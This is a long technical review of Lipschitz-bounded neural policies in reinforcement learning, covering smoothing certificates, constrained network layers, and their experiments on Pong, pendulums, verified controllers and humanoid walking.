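The results varied a lot between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,689 for the limited Walker2D policy under attack. A stronger attack might do more damage. Policies lost reward even without sensor errors when the limit was too small. Wu and colleagues point out that a large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a policy is fragile.

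### Certifying a policy that adds noise

Another approach makes the policy robust by adding noise to its observations. It comes from randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier return the answer it is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to the input. If one answer is sufficiently more likely than the others, the smoothed classifier's output provably stays the same for every change to the input up to a certain Euclidean length, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. For a policy with a few discrete actions, this guarantees that changes to the observation within that length don't change the action.

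Guaranteeing every action separately is often too much to ask. In the video game Pong, the actions matter most when the ball is approaching the paddle, but a certificate that requires every action to stay the same fails if a single irrelevant one changes. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certify the total reward directly. Their policy adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation. The adversary can adapt to everything that has happened so far, but has a budget B for the whole episode:

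√(‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

If the noisy policy achieves some total reward with probability p when nobody interferes, it still achieves it under attack with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.9, this is 0.61 if B equals σ and 0.24 if B is twice σ. The guarantee uses neither a Lipschitz constant nor a model of the plant, only enough sample episodes to estimate p.

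The proof is difficult because noise at one step affects later states, and an adversary can respond to those states. Kumar and colleagues prove that no such adaptive strategy does better, in the worst case, than using the whole perturbation budget on one coordinate of the first observation. They also construct a task and a policy for which the bound is exact. In Pong and a cart-pole task, the certified average reward was higher than what undefended policies achieved under an actual attack.

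The error budget covers the whole episode, so persistent errors accumulate. An error of size e at each of T steps uses e√T of the budget. With σ = 0.2 and e = 0.02, this total reaches σ after 100 steps and 2σ after 400, so the guaranteed probability keeps falling as the episode gets longer. The range certificate of Wang, Weng and Daniel has no such time limit, but it requires a plant model. Smoothing also certifies only the noisy policy, and the added noise is itself a sensor error. On the plant 1.2x + u with k = 1.2, it makes the state fluctuate with a standard deviation of 1.2σ even without an attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports experiments in which more noise improved robustness but too much lowered the reward.

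*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that the certified return still drops quickly to zero as the adversary's budget grows. Earlier methods simply trained the policy with the same noise they later added. The paper's method adds a term to the training loss that rewards a larger certified budget, which as much as doubled the certified return. It is for policies with discrete actions.

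An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that also penalises variation in the total reward R:

(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0.

For small β, this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The derivation assumes that the adversary changes only the first observation. The lemma of Kumar and colleagues suggests that this assumption loses no generality for a Euclidean budget.

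The certificate depends on how much an attack with budget B can change the probability of any event, which is at most 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. In the Lunar Lander task, where a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad, σ was 0.05, so the change can be as large as 38 percentage points for a budget of 0.05 and 99.7 percentage points for a budget of 0.3. The experiment's plots include budgets up to 1, but a certificate for a budget that large can guarantee little more than the lowest possible reward.

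Li and colleagues found that policies trained to avoid risk usually had better certificates, even for average reward, but that too much caution reversed the effect. In Lunar Lander, the certified average reward improved as training became more cautious, with β going from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. They explain the benefit using the example of a machine that wears out and can be repaired at a cost. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold. A cautious policy sets that threshold lower, so a wrong reading is less likely to delay a necessary repair. Such a policy switches actions abruptly at the threshold, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, but its certified reward can still be high.

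### How the norm changes the guarantee

All these guarantees depend on the norm used to measure the error. The policy u = −(3θ + 4ω) has a Lipschitz constant of 5 in the Euclidean norm and 7 if the input norm is the largest absolute entry. Suppose the angle reading is off by at most 0.01 and the velocity reading by at most 0.1. The action is then off by at most 3 · 0.01 + 4 · 0.1 = 0.43. The Euclidean bound gives 0.50 and the largest-entry bound 0.70, because neither accounts for the angle sensor's greater accuracy. Dividing each reading by its error limit before applying the largest-entry norm gives a bound of exactly 0.43.

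The choice of norm matters far more with camera images. An 84 by 84 image has 7,056 pixels, so if each can be off by e, the Euclidean length of the error can reach e√7,056 = 84e. A policy that returns the value of a single pixel has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in both the Euclidean and maximum norms. Its action is off by at most e, but the Euclidean bound is 84e. For a policy that returns the average of all pixels, the Euclidean constant is 1/84, so both norms give the correct limit of e. When every pixel can have an error, the Euclidean bound can therefore be up to 84 times as large as the maximum-norm bound, depending on the policy.

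Smoothing with Gaussian noise has the same problem over a whole episode. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an attacker can change every pixel by 1/255, one step on the usual 0–255 scale, in each of 1,000 frames. The total change then has a Euclidean length of about 10.4. A noise standard deviation σ of that size would be about ten times the full range of brightness and would hide almost everything in the image. Changing one pixel from black to white in a single frame, however, has a length of only 1. A Euclidean guarantee is therefore better suited to a few large errors than to small errors everywhere.

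The bound on outputs also needs converting if the training method and the guarantee use different norms. Wu and colleagues limit the change in any single action to d, then multiply by the number of actions, m, to bound the Euclidean change. Multiplying by √m is enough, because the squared Euclidean change is the sum of m squared changes, each at most d². For the Humanoid robot, which has 17 actions, this lowers the factor from 17 to about 4.1 without changing the policy.

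## Building the limit into the policy network

Training algorithms can enforce a Lipschitz limit by penalising steep policies or by shrinking the weights after a learning step, as Jin and Lavaei do. Designers can instead build the network so that it satisfies the limit whatever the training algorithm does. The algorithm adjusts free parameters, and a fixed formula turns them into weights that keep the network within the limit. For a single weight w and a limit of 1, the formula could be w = tanh θ, because tanh θ lies between −1 and 1 for every θ.

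Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, call this a direct parameterization. Ordinary gradient methods work with it unchanged, and the policy stays within the limit throughout training. Constructing networks with a bound of 1 is enough, because multiplying both the input and the output by √γ changes the bound to γ.

### Layers with a norm of at most 1

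The simplest constructions give every weight matrix a spectral norm of at most 1. The product of these norms is then also at most 1, so the whole network has a Lipschitz bound of 1.

Spectral normalisation divides an unconstrained weight matrix by its largest singular value. The algorithm in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) estimates that value with one iteration of the power method per weight update, starting from the vector it found at the previous update. Until the estimate converges, it is too low, so the normalised matrix has a norm slightly above 1. Prach and Lampert (2022) point out in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* that a strict guarantee requires running the power method to convergence.

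Spectral normalisation fixes only the largest singular value, and the others are often much smaller. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the largest singular value is about twice the factor by which the matrix stretches a typical vector. After normalisation, such a layer halves a typical signal, and five of them reduce it to about 3% of its original size, before the activation functions shrink it further. Prach and Lampert explain that gradients shrink in the same way as they pass back through the network, which can slow training.

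Their own almost-orthogonal (AOL) layers rescale each column of a free matrix P separately. The weight matrix is W = PD, where D is a diagonal matrix with the entries

Dᵢ = 1 / √(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ).

Each entry of PᵀP is the inner product of two columns, so a column that overlaps with many others shrinks more. (Barbara and colleagues print the formula without the reciprocal, which would enlarge long columns instead of shrinking them.) If the columns are orthogonal, W preserves the length of every input. Otherwise its norm can fall below 1. For example, if a layer has three inputs and two outputs, and its columns are unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, all their inner products are −½, so each column shrinks by a factor of √2 and the layer's norm is only 0.87. Training favours nearly orthogonal columns because other matrices leave part of the allowed slope unused. The rescaling takes little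 compute and keeps every zero in P, which is useful for decentralized policies.

Cayley layers make the weight matrix exactly orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, start with a free square matrix P, form A = P − Pᵀ and compute

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

In two dimensions, A contains a single free number a, and W is a rotation by 2·arctan(a). All singular values of W are 1, so signals don't shrink from layer to layer. This also means that a square Cayley layer can't discard any of its inputs, though a layer with fewer outputs than inputs can. The formula can't produce matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, such as reflections, and it requires a matrix inverse at every training step.

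With ordinary activation functions, all three constructions are unable to represent some functions that respect the limit. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, consider networks whose weight matrices have norms of at most 1 and whose activation functions act on each neuron separately, never decrease and have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They prove that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. These networks therefore can't compute |x|, although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The difficulty with ReLU is that a neuron's output is zero, and so is its gradient, whenever its input is negative.

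Anil and colleagues solve this with an activation function that sorts its inputs, which rearranges the numbers without shrinking any of them. In its simplest form, MaxMin, it takes two numbers and returns the larger and the smaller. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, it returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, which an output layer of norm 1 can combine into |x|.

### The Sandwich layer

Wang and Manchester keep the ordinary activation functions but limit each of them together with the weights on both sides. Their Sandwich layer computes

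h_out = √2 · AᵀΨ σ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹B h_in + b),

where σ is the activation function and Ψ a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. A Cayley transform produces A and B from free parameters so that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, as a short calculation shows. In the worst case, every neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. For unit vectors q in the input space and p in the output space, let a = Ap and b = Bq. Ψ cancels, so a change in the direction q changes the output in the direction p at the rate 2·Σaᵢbᵢ, where the sum runs over the neurons that are on. Since 4aᵢbᵢ ≤ (aᵢ + bᵢ)², this rate is at most ½‖Ap + Bq‖². The condition on A and B limits ‖Ap + Bq‖² to ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² = 2, so the rate is at most 1.

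The construction can represent |x| with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound of 1, even though the product of the norms is still 2. If Ψ = I, B is the column (1, −1)/√2 and all four entries of A are ½, the neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the layer returns |x|/√2 twice. An output layer of norm 1 then combines these into |x|.

Wang and Manchester prove that stacked Sandwich layers represent exactly the networks that LipSDP certifies at the chosen bound. These include every network whose layer norms multiply to no more than that bound, so a Sandwich network can represent every policy that the other three constructions can with the same layer sizes.

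A Sandwich network still can't represent every policy within its limit. LipSDP returns a bound of 2 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), even though this function equals x, so a Sandwich network with a bound of 1 can produce only x/2 from these two neurons. On a limited range of inputs, a bias avoids this restriction, because ReLU(x + 10) − 10 equals x for all x above −10.

Wang and Manchester fitted networks to a square wave, which a network fits best by being as steep at the jumps as its limit allows. The table shows the steepest slope they found in each trained network as a percentage of that network's limit.

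| Limit | AOL | Orthogonal | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 45% | 73% | 99% |
| 10 | 48% | 65% | 94% |

In the Sandwich network with a limit of 1, the product of the weight matrices' norms was 65.9. An engineer who computed the product bound from the trained weights alone would overestimate the Lipschitz constant 66-fold.

### Swinging up a pendulum

Barbara and colleagues tested these constructions in reinforcement learning. The first task was to swing up a pendulum with a motor limited to 1 newton-metre in either direction. They trained ten unconstrained policies and, for each of several Lipschitz bounds, ten Sandwich policies. The Sandwich networks had 21 neurons per layer and the unconstrained ones had 32, so the two types had similar numbers of trainable parameters.

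A Sandwich policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 earned a reward of −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained policy. Under this bound, the observation must change by at least 0.5 for the policy to fully reverse the torque, whereas the unconstrained policy switches abruptly.

The difference mattered when the observations were wrong. In one test they arrived 0.1 seconds late. In another, an attacker could shift each observation by up to 0.11 and used gradient descent through the simulator to find the most damaging sequence of shifts. In both tests, the unconstrained policy failed to hold the pendulum upright, while the Sandwich policy succeeded, with small oscillations under attack. Its bound ensures that a shift of 0.11 changes the torque by at most 0.44 newton-metres. The bound also limits the effect of a delay, because a late observation is off by the distance the state has moved in the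 meantime.

Tolerance to delays and attacks generally improved as the bound fell, but a bound of 3 hurt performance. Barbara and colleagues attribute this loss to the limit itself, because the optimal swing-up policy isn't smooth. The experiment can't confirm their explanation, since they tested only Sandwich layers on the pendulum and kept training settings tuned for the unconstrained network.

### Four constructions play Pong

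Barbara and colleagues compared the constructions on the video game Pong, in which the policy receives greyscale images and moves a paddle. The final score ranges from −21 to 21. They trained four policies for each combination of construction and bound, and played 20 games with each policy. The table gives mean scores and, in brackets, the steepest slope found by a gradient search.

| Bound | Spectral normalisation | AOL | Cayley | Sandwich |
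|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 (1.14) | −18.9 (1.40) | 13.6 (4.56) | 17.5 (4.16) |
| 10 | −19.4 (2.78) | −16.9 (2.95) | 17.8 (8.99) | 19.5 (6.90) |
| 20 | −18.7 (6.05) | −9.3 (7.62) | 20.0 (16.6) | 20.2 (12.4) |
| 60 | 1.2 (24.7) | 1.3 (15.3) | 20.6 (34.8) | 20.6 (28.0) |
| 100 | 14.8 (42.4) | 8.9 (17.4) | 20.4 (47.0) | 20.2 (42.5) |

The unconstrained policies scored 20.1, with a sampled slope of 738. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the Sandwich policies nearly matched that score, while the policies with spectral normalisation lost almost every point.

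Barbara and colleagues measured robustness as the smallest perturbation that made each policy lose on average. They tested uniform random noise, attacks limited in Euclidean length, and attacks limited in size per pixel. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Policy | Random noise | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation, 100 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
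| AOL, 100 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Cayley, 10 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich, 10 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich, 100 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

The Sandwich policies with a bound of 10 tolerated Euclidean attacks more than ten times as large as the unconstrained policies did, but they tolerated less than twice as much random noise. A plausible reason is that random noise rarely points in a policy's most sensitive direction, so even a steep policy tolerates a fair amount of it. The successful Euclidean attacks on the Sandwich policies made the opponent's paddle appear in the wrong place and hid the puck.

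The size of attack a policy can withstand doesn't depend on slope alone. With a bound of 100, policies built with spectral normalisation and with Sandwich layers had almost the same sampled slope, about 42, but the Sandwich policies withstood Euclidean attacks twice as large. They also scored higher, 20.2 compared with 14.8, and a policy that wins by a wide margin can make more mistakes before it loses.

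### Harm from the limit and harm from the construction

The best score at each bound shows the most that the limit itself could have lowered performance. With a bound of 10, the Sandwich policies scored only 0.6 points less than the unconstrained ones. With a bound of 5, the gap was 2.6 points, and the policies withstood slightly smaller attacks than at 10. Barbara and colleagues warn that the Sandwich policies with a bound of 5 may not have finished training and might have improved further. The limit itself may therefore account for only part of the 2.6-point gap.

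With a Lipschitz bound of 10 on both, spectral normalisation scored 38.9 points less than the Sandwich layer, so the bound can't explain the difference. Barbara and colleagues suggest that spectral normalisation and AOL restrict the policy to a small set of very smooth functions that includes no good policies.

This explanation can't be right for spectral normalisation if the layers have the same shapes. Every orthogonal matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so spectral normalisation leaves it unchanged, and spectrally normalised layers can represent every policy that Cayley layers can. That includes the Cayley policies that scored 17.8 at a bound of 10, but training with spectral normalisation didn't find them.

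The sampled slopes also suggest a training problem. At a bound of 60, policies with spectral normalisation reached a slope of 24.7 but scored only 1.2, while Sandwich policies with a slope of 4.16 scored 17.5. Barbara and colleagues report that policies with spectral normalisation or AOL learned extremely slowly even at the larger bounds where they eventually won, which fits the shrinking signals and gradients that Prach and Lampert describe. All policies used default settings chosen for unconstrained networks, so other settings or longer training might narrow the gap.

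Sandwich policies also beat Cayley policies at tight limits, even though they used less of the allowed slope (69% versus 90% at a bound of 10). Cayley layers preserve length in every direction, so Cayley policies tend to use the allowed slope whether or not the task needs it. A Sandwich policy can be less steep where that helps. A sampled slope well below the bound can therefore mean either that the construction prevents the policy from using the full slope or that the task doesn't need a steeper policy.

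In their aircraft experiment, Takase and colleagues enforced the small-gain limit with spectral normalisation and got a poor policy. Some of the poor performance may have come from spectral normalisation rather than the limit, since the Pong policies trained that way at a bound of 10 reached only 28% of their allowed slope. A Sandwich policy under the same limit would have been a fairer test of the limit itself.

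### Training for classification

The constructions had already ranked in the same order in image classification. Wang and Manchester trained networks with about 3 million parameters and a Lipschitz limit of 2 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. AOL networks classified 30.4% of the test images correctly, orthogonal networks 48.7% and Sandwich networks 54.2%. The ranking stayed the same when they altered the images to cause errors.

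Ul Abdeen and colleagues (2025) applied their scalable training method only to classification and left reinforcement learning to future work, so their results don't test the pattern from Pong. On MNIST digits, the method lowered the reported bound from 140.6 for an ordinary network to 10.3 while accuracy rose from 96.5% to 97.8%, so a tight limit evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy on an easy task.

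Like spectral normalisation, the method multiplies one number per layer to obtain the bound. To save time, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns than the layer has inputs, then compares the result with the layer's limit. The resulting bound holds with high probability, according to ul Abdeen and colleagues. But the check misses the layer's slope in directions perpendicular to all those columns, and because the random matrix stays fixed during training, the weights can grow in these directions. A reliable bound therefore requires computing the exact spectral norms after training, which takes little time.

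### Learning a controller together with its stability proof

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains two Lipschitz-bounded networks together, a policy and a Lyapunov function V. V must decrease along every trajectory outside a small ball around the equilibrium, even under the worst permitted disturbance. If it does, every trajectory that starts where V is below a certain level stays in that region and ends up near the equilibrium.

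Both networks first learn to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear controller that minimises a quadratic cost for a linear model of the plant. The training loss then penalises sampled states where V isn't positive or doesn't fall, and rewards a larger safe region. After training, a separate program verifies the result.

The verifier uses a grid of cells, like that of Badings and colleagues. But instead of the Lipschitz correction K·d for a cell of radius d, it can use the slope at the centre of the cell and a bound H on how fast the slope changes, and subtract at most

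(slope at the centre)·d + ½Hd².

With K = 1, H = 10, d = 0.01 and a slope of 0.1 at the centre, this reduces the correction from 0.01 to 0.0015. A steep region elsewhere no longer determines the correction for this cell. The Lipschitz construction helps because it gives simple formulas for H and for a similar bound on the third derivatives of V.

On a cart that balances a pole, the verifier did not finish within four hours using only Lipschitz constants. With the extra derivatives, checking that V is positive took 0.35 seconds for the smallest network, and checking that V falls took 13 seconds. The method still scales poorly. For a robot arm with eight state variables, the second check took 9.5 hours.

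The verifier can report success when its upper and lower estimates differ by no more than 10⁻⁶, even if the lower one is slightly negative. For the cart, a quadrotor and the robot arm, this tolerance is larger than the rate at which V must decrease just outside the excluded ball, so a run that stops this way doesn't strictly prove that V decreases there. A smaller tolerance would fix this.

For the pendulum, the verified region covered 72% to 75% of the state space, depending on the number of layers in V, compared with 23% for the LQR controller and 29% for an earlier neural method. For the cart, it covered about 5.4%, compared with 0.19% for LQR.

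The policies had much looser limits than a small-gain proof would normally allow. The paper set each limit at or slightly above the norm of the LQR controller's gain matrix, at 38 for the pendulum and 84 for the cart. These limits make the proof easier to compute but provide little protection against sensor errors. With a limit of 84, an observation error of 0.01 can change the force on the cart by up to 0.84 newtons. The paper recommends filtering noisy measurements before they reach such a policy.

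The paper also compared three constructions by the share of the state space in the verified region, averaged over different numbers of layers in V:

| System | Spectral normalisation | Orthogonal | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 59.5% | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| Cart and pole | 5.34% | 5.30% | 5.40% |

Sandwich layers again performed best, clearly on the pendulum but by a negligible margin on the cart. Spectral normalisation, which had collapsed in Pong, performed about as well as orthogonal layers here. The policies had only one hidden layer, so signals had fewer layers in which to shrink, and training started from a working linear controller instead of random play. Both differences fit the view that spectral normalisation failed in Pong because of problems during training. However, the size of the verified region depends on V as well as on the policy, so the pendulum result doesn't show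 how much of the Sandwich layer's lead came from better control.

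## Direction-dependent limits for walking robots

A humanoid with 19 joints has about 50 state variables, far more than the robot arm whose controller took hours to verify. The humanoid's equations of motion also change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground. Engineers who train walking robots usually don't attempt a stability proof and use Lipschitz limits only to stop the robot from shaking.

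### Jitter and the sampled penalty

In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) attribute the shaking to two unrealistic assumptions in the simulator, that motors respond instantly and that their torque has no limit. A policy trained under these assumptions can switch abruptly between large torques in opposite directions, which real motors can't do.

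Engineers usually add rewards for smooth motion or pass the actions through a low-pass filter. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, object that the rewards have many weights to tune and that filters hamper exploration. They penalise the policy's slopes instead. Their policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s, and they start from the constraint that the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to s never exceeds a constant K. They then relax it in three steps:

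1. They replace the maximum over all states and actions with an average over those that the robot visits in training.
2. They replace the constraint with a penalty that has a fixed weight λ.
3. They drop K, because subtracting a constant doesn't affect training.

This leaves the expected reward minus λ times the average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖². For Gaussian actions with the same standard deviation σ in every state, averaging over the actions gives the sum of all the squared slopes in the Jacobian, divided by σ². Every slope therefore counts equally, whichever joint it affects. A policy can also cut the penalty to a quarter by doubling σ, without becoming less steep.

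An average over samples is much weaker than a proved bound. If a policy has a slope of 0.5 at 999 sampled states and 30 at one other, its root-mean-square slope over those samples is only 1.07, although its Lipschitz constant is at least 30. Wu and colleagues rejected a certificate based on local slopes because it would require the gradient at every state.

As a way to reduce jitter, the penalty works well. Chen and colleagues measured jitter as the third derivative of the actions over time:

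| Smoothing method | Action jitter | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.19 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 26.56 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.002 | 3.21 | 26.03 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.17 | 16.11 |

The larger weight made the robot sluggish, cutting its average joint speed by about three quarters. Four real humanoids walked over smooth, soft and rough ground using policies trained only in simulation with λ = 0.002. The hardware measurements include no other smoothing method, so the comparison with rewards and filters comes from simulation.

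*DAMP* (2026) still uses the same penalty for humanoid walking. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) penalises the Jacobian of the action itself, which removes the dependence on σ, and introduces a network architecture whose action Jacobian takes little computation.

### Penalties over a neighbourhood

A gradient describes the policy only infinitesimally close to a state, whereas sensor noise moves the observation by a finite amount. *L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) therefore penalises differences between the policy's action distributions at a state and at a random point in a box around it. The size of the box depends on how far the robot moves in one time step. If a joint moves from 0.50 to 0.53 radians, the method samples angles between 0.47 and 0.53. The penalty is stronger for points near the centre, and the policy can behave differently outside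 the box.

Kobayashi tested L2C2 on four simulated tasks with noisy observations. On all four, average rewards were higher than without a penalty, and on three, the change between successive actions fell by 11% to 27%. On the fourth, a hopping robot, the change rose slightly, which Kobayashi attributes to a different and better way of moving. An earlier method, CAPS, penalises differences between successive actions and between actions at randomly perturbed states, regardless of how far apart the states are. It nearly froze the policies, and on a four-legged walking task it earned a third of the reward achieved without smoothing, although Kobayashi used untuned default settings for CAPS.

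In later experiments, L2C2 often smoothed very little. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) traces this to three faults in the implementation.

The distance measure takes the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, one per state variable. With 50 variables, the largest averages 0.98, so almost every sample counts as distant and receives a weight near the minimum. The redesign raises the distance to a power of about 0.9n, which spreads the values over the whole range.

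Another fault is that the original measure of difference between action distributions can't exceed 1. For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, it equals 1 − exp(−Δ²/8σ²). At Δ = 6σ this is 0.99 and almost flat, so training gets hardly any signal where the policy changes most abruptly. The redesign uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for these Gaussians is Δ²/2σ² and keeps growing with Δ.

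Finally, the original averages the penalty over the batch, although a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst case. The new version weights each sample in proportion to exp(penalty/average penalty), so a sample with five times the average penalty gets about 55 times the weight of an average one. This brings the penalty closer to a maximum, but only over the sampled states.

The redesigned penalty made actions smoother in all six combinations of three tasks and two learning algorithms, and it improved the reward in five. Kobayashi and Yamanaka then used the penalty to train a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Over ten trials, the robot followed velocity commands about as accurately as with an unpenalised policy, but with lower joint speeds, torques and energy use. When they removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell over with the unpenalised policy but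 kept walking with the penalised one.

Both versions of L2C2 fill the neighbourhood with artificial states, some of which the robot could never reach. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* avoids this with ASAP, a method that treats two states as similar if both can follow the same previous state. An extra output of the network predicts the next action from the previous state, and a penalty pulls the actual action towards the prediction. If noise leads from the same previous state to slightly different states, the penalty pulls all their actions towards the same value. A second term, from an earlier method, penalises changes in the rate at which actions change.

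ASAP lowered a score for high-frequency oscillation by an average of 43.3% over six simulated tasks when used with PPO, a common learning algorithm, and by 27.9% with SAC, another common one. The PPO average is high largely because of a hopping task and a walking task, where the score fell by 90% and 80%, compared with 17% to 29% on the other four. The borrowed term alone achieved 96% and 86% of the reduction in those two tasks, so aligning actions with predictions contributed relatively little. ASAP also reduced a simulated robot arm's average positioning error from 0.90 to 0.62 cm, but it wasn't tried on a physical robot.

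### How the policy changes a joint's stiffness

*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) derives slope limits from the maximum stiffness permitted in each direction for a hand or the whole body. This lets an engineer specify how the robot should respond to a push, which none of the penalties above allows.

Their policy, like that of Chen and colleagues, doesn't command torques directly. Fifty times per second it sends target angles to a servo, which applies the torque

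τ = K_p(q_target − q) − K_d · dq/dt.

Here q contains the joint angles, K_p and K_d are fixed gains, and the target is α = 0.25 times the policy's output. If something pushes a joint away from its target, the servo pushes back with stiffness K_p. But the policy also reads the joint angle and may move the target. With J for the policy's Jacobian with respect to the joint angles, the combined stiffness is

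K_eq = K_p(I − αJ).

For a single joint with a servo stiffness of 100 N·m per radian, this gives:

| Policy slope J | Combined stiffness |
|---|---|
| −2 | 150 |
| 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 6 | −50 |

A positive slope makes the joint softer because the target follows the push. At a slope of 4, the target moves as far as the joint, and above 4, the servo pushes the joint further in the direction of the push.

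A scalar limit of 2 on the size of J allows any stiffness from 50 to 150. Tightening the limit to zero leaves the stiffness at 100, the value for the servo alone. Guaranteeing a stiffness of at most 50 requires a slope of at least 2, which no upper limit on its size can ensure. Like the small-gain test, such a limit does not account for the sign of the slope.

He and Nakamura encountered this problem in simulation on a Unitree G1 humanoid. They set the scalar limit to 2.0 and report that lowering it further led directly to unstable control. Even at that limit, the robot was less compliant than they wanted. When they pushed its pelvis with 150 N for 0.05 seconds, it responded much as it did under their stiffest direction-dependent setting.

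The formula for K_eq assumes that the policy reacts immediately. At 50 updates per second, up to 0.02 seconds can pass before the target moves, and until then the joint has the full stiffness of the servo. The policy's slope therefore makes little difference for very short impacts.

### A matrix in place of one number

A scalar limit L on the Jacobian's norm is equivalent to JJᵀ ⪯ L²I, where A ⪯ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalues. He and Nakamura define a direction-dependent limit by replacing L²I with the square of a matrix K. For example, if K is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, the limit on the first action's steepness is four times the limit on the second's. This limit still ignores the sign of J, because J and −J give the same JJᵀ. For stiffness, they therefore limit K_p(I − αJ) instead of J.

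The calculation starts from the stiffness limit for the task. Suppose the hand's stiffness may be at most 200 N/m, and a single joint moves the hand on a lever 0.3 m long. Turning the joint by a small angle moves the hand by 0.3 times that angle, and the resulting force acts on the same lever, so the joint's stiffness may be at most 0.3² · 200 = 18 N·m per radian. With many joints, different combinations of joint stiffnesses give the same hand stiffness. The null-space stiffness is an extra setting for joint movements that don't move the hand. The calculation depends on which feet support the robot, so the training program detects ground contact and switches between the cases.

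The result is a matrix K_max of permitted joint stiffness. He and Nakamura factor it as K_max = RRᵀ and penalise

(‖R⁻¹K_p(I − αJ)‖₂ − 1)² whenever the norm exceeds 1.

They average this penalty over sampled observations and add it to the training loss with a weight of 0.5. Unlike the penalty of Chen and colleagues, it is zero for any policy within the limit, so it doesn't keep reducing the slopes.

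However, the printed formula doesn't match the budget. For one joint, R is the square root of K_max, so the penalty begins when the stiffness exceeds √K_max, and a budget of 50 becomes a limit of about 7. Multiplying by the inverse of R on both sides, as R⁻¹K_eq(R⁻¹)ᵀ, would give the intended limit. For budgets above 1, the printed version is stricter than intended. If the training program uses it, it penalizes many policies that meet the budget, and their final stiffness depends on how the penalty trades off against the reward.

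### Compliance and jitter in simulation

He and Nakamura trained policies with three stiffness settings. For the centre of mass, the horizontal limit was 1,000 N/m in "high-stiff" and 200 N/m in "compliance" and "hard-nullspace". The vertical limit was 20,000 N/m in all three, so that the robot could yield sideways without sagging. The null-space stiffness was 100 in "high-stiff", 50 in "compliance" and 500 in "hard-nullspace".

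After the push to the pelvis, the high-stiffness robot swayed and returned to its starting position, while the compliant one moved further and didn't return. This description follows the paper's figure caption and explanation, although one sentence in the paper swaps the two responses.

A second test applied a constant 40 N to one hand. With a budget of 1,000 N/m, the measured stiffness was about 1,000. Lowering the budget to 200 reduced the stiffness only to about 400, twice the intended limit, so the hand yielded by 10 cm instead of at least 20. One reason may be that the policy takes the last five time steps as input, while the penalty covers its response to only one of them. A constant load shifts the joint angles in all five. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness. Action jitter more than doubled when they penalised the current observation but not the history.

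For walking, He and Nakamura gave random velocity commands to robots in 1,024 simulated environments. The table shows means and spreads, and lower values are better in every column.

| Policy | Action jitter (×10⁴) | Joint velocity jitter (×10⁵) | Torque jitter (×10⁵) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stiff | 3.08 ± 0.19 | 1.97 ± 0.17 | 4.89 ± 0.34 | 4.77 ± 3.07 |
| Compliance | 3.19 ± 0.28 | 2.03 ± 0.28 | 5.04 ± 0.38 | 4.99 ± 5.17 |
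| Hard-nullspace | 3.03 ± 0.17 | 1.84 ± 0.16 | 4.80 ± 0.22 | 4.86 ± 4.47 |
| Scalar limit of 2.0 | 3.52 ± 7.00 | 1.74 ± 1.96 | 4.47 ± 5.01 | 5.09 ± 4.76 |
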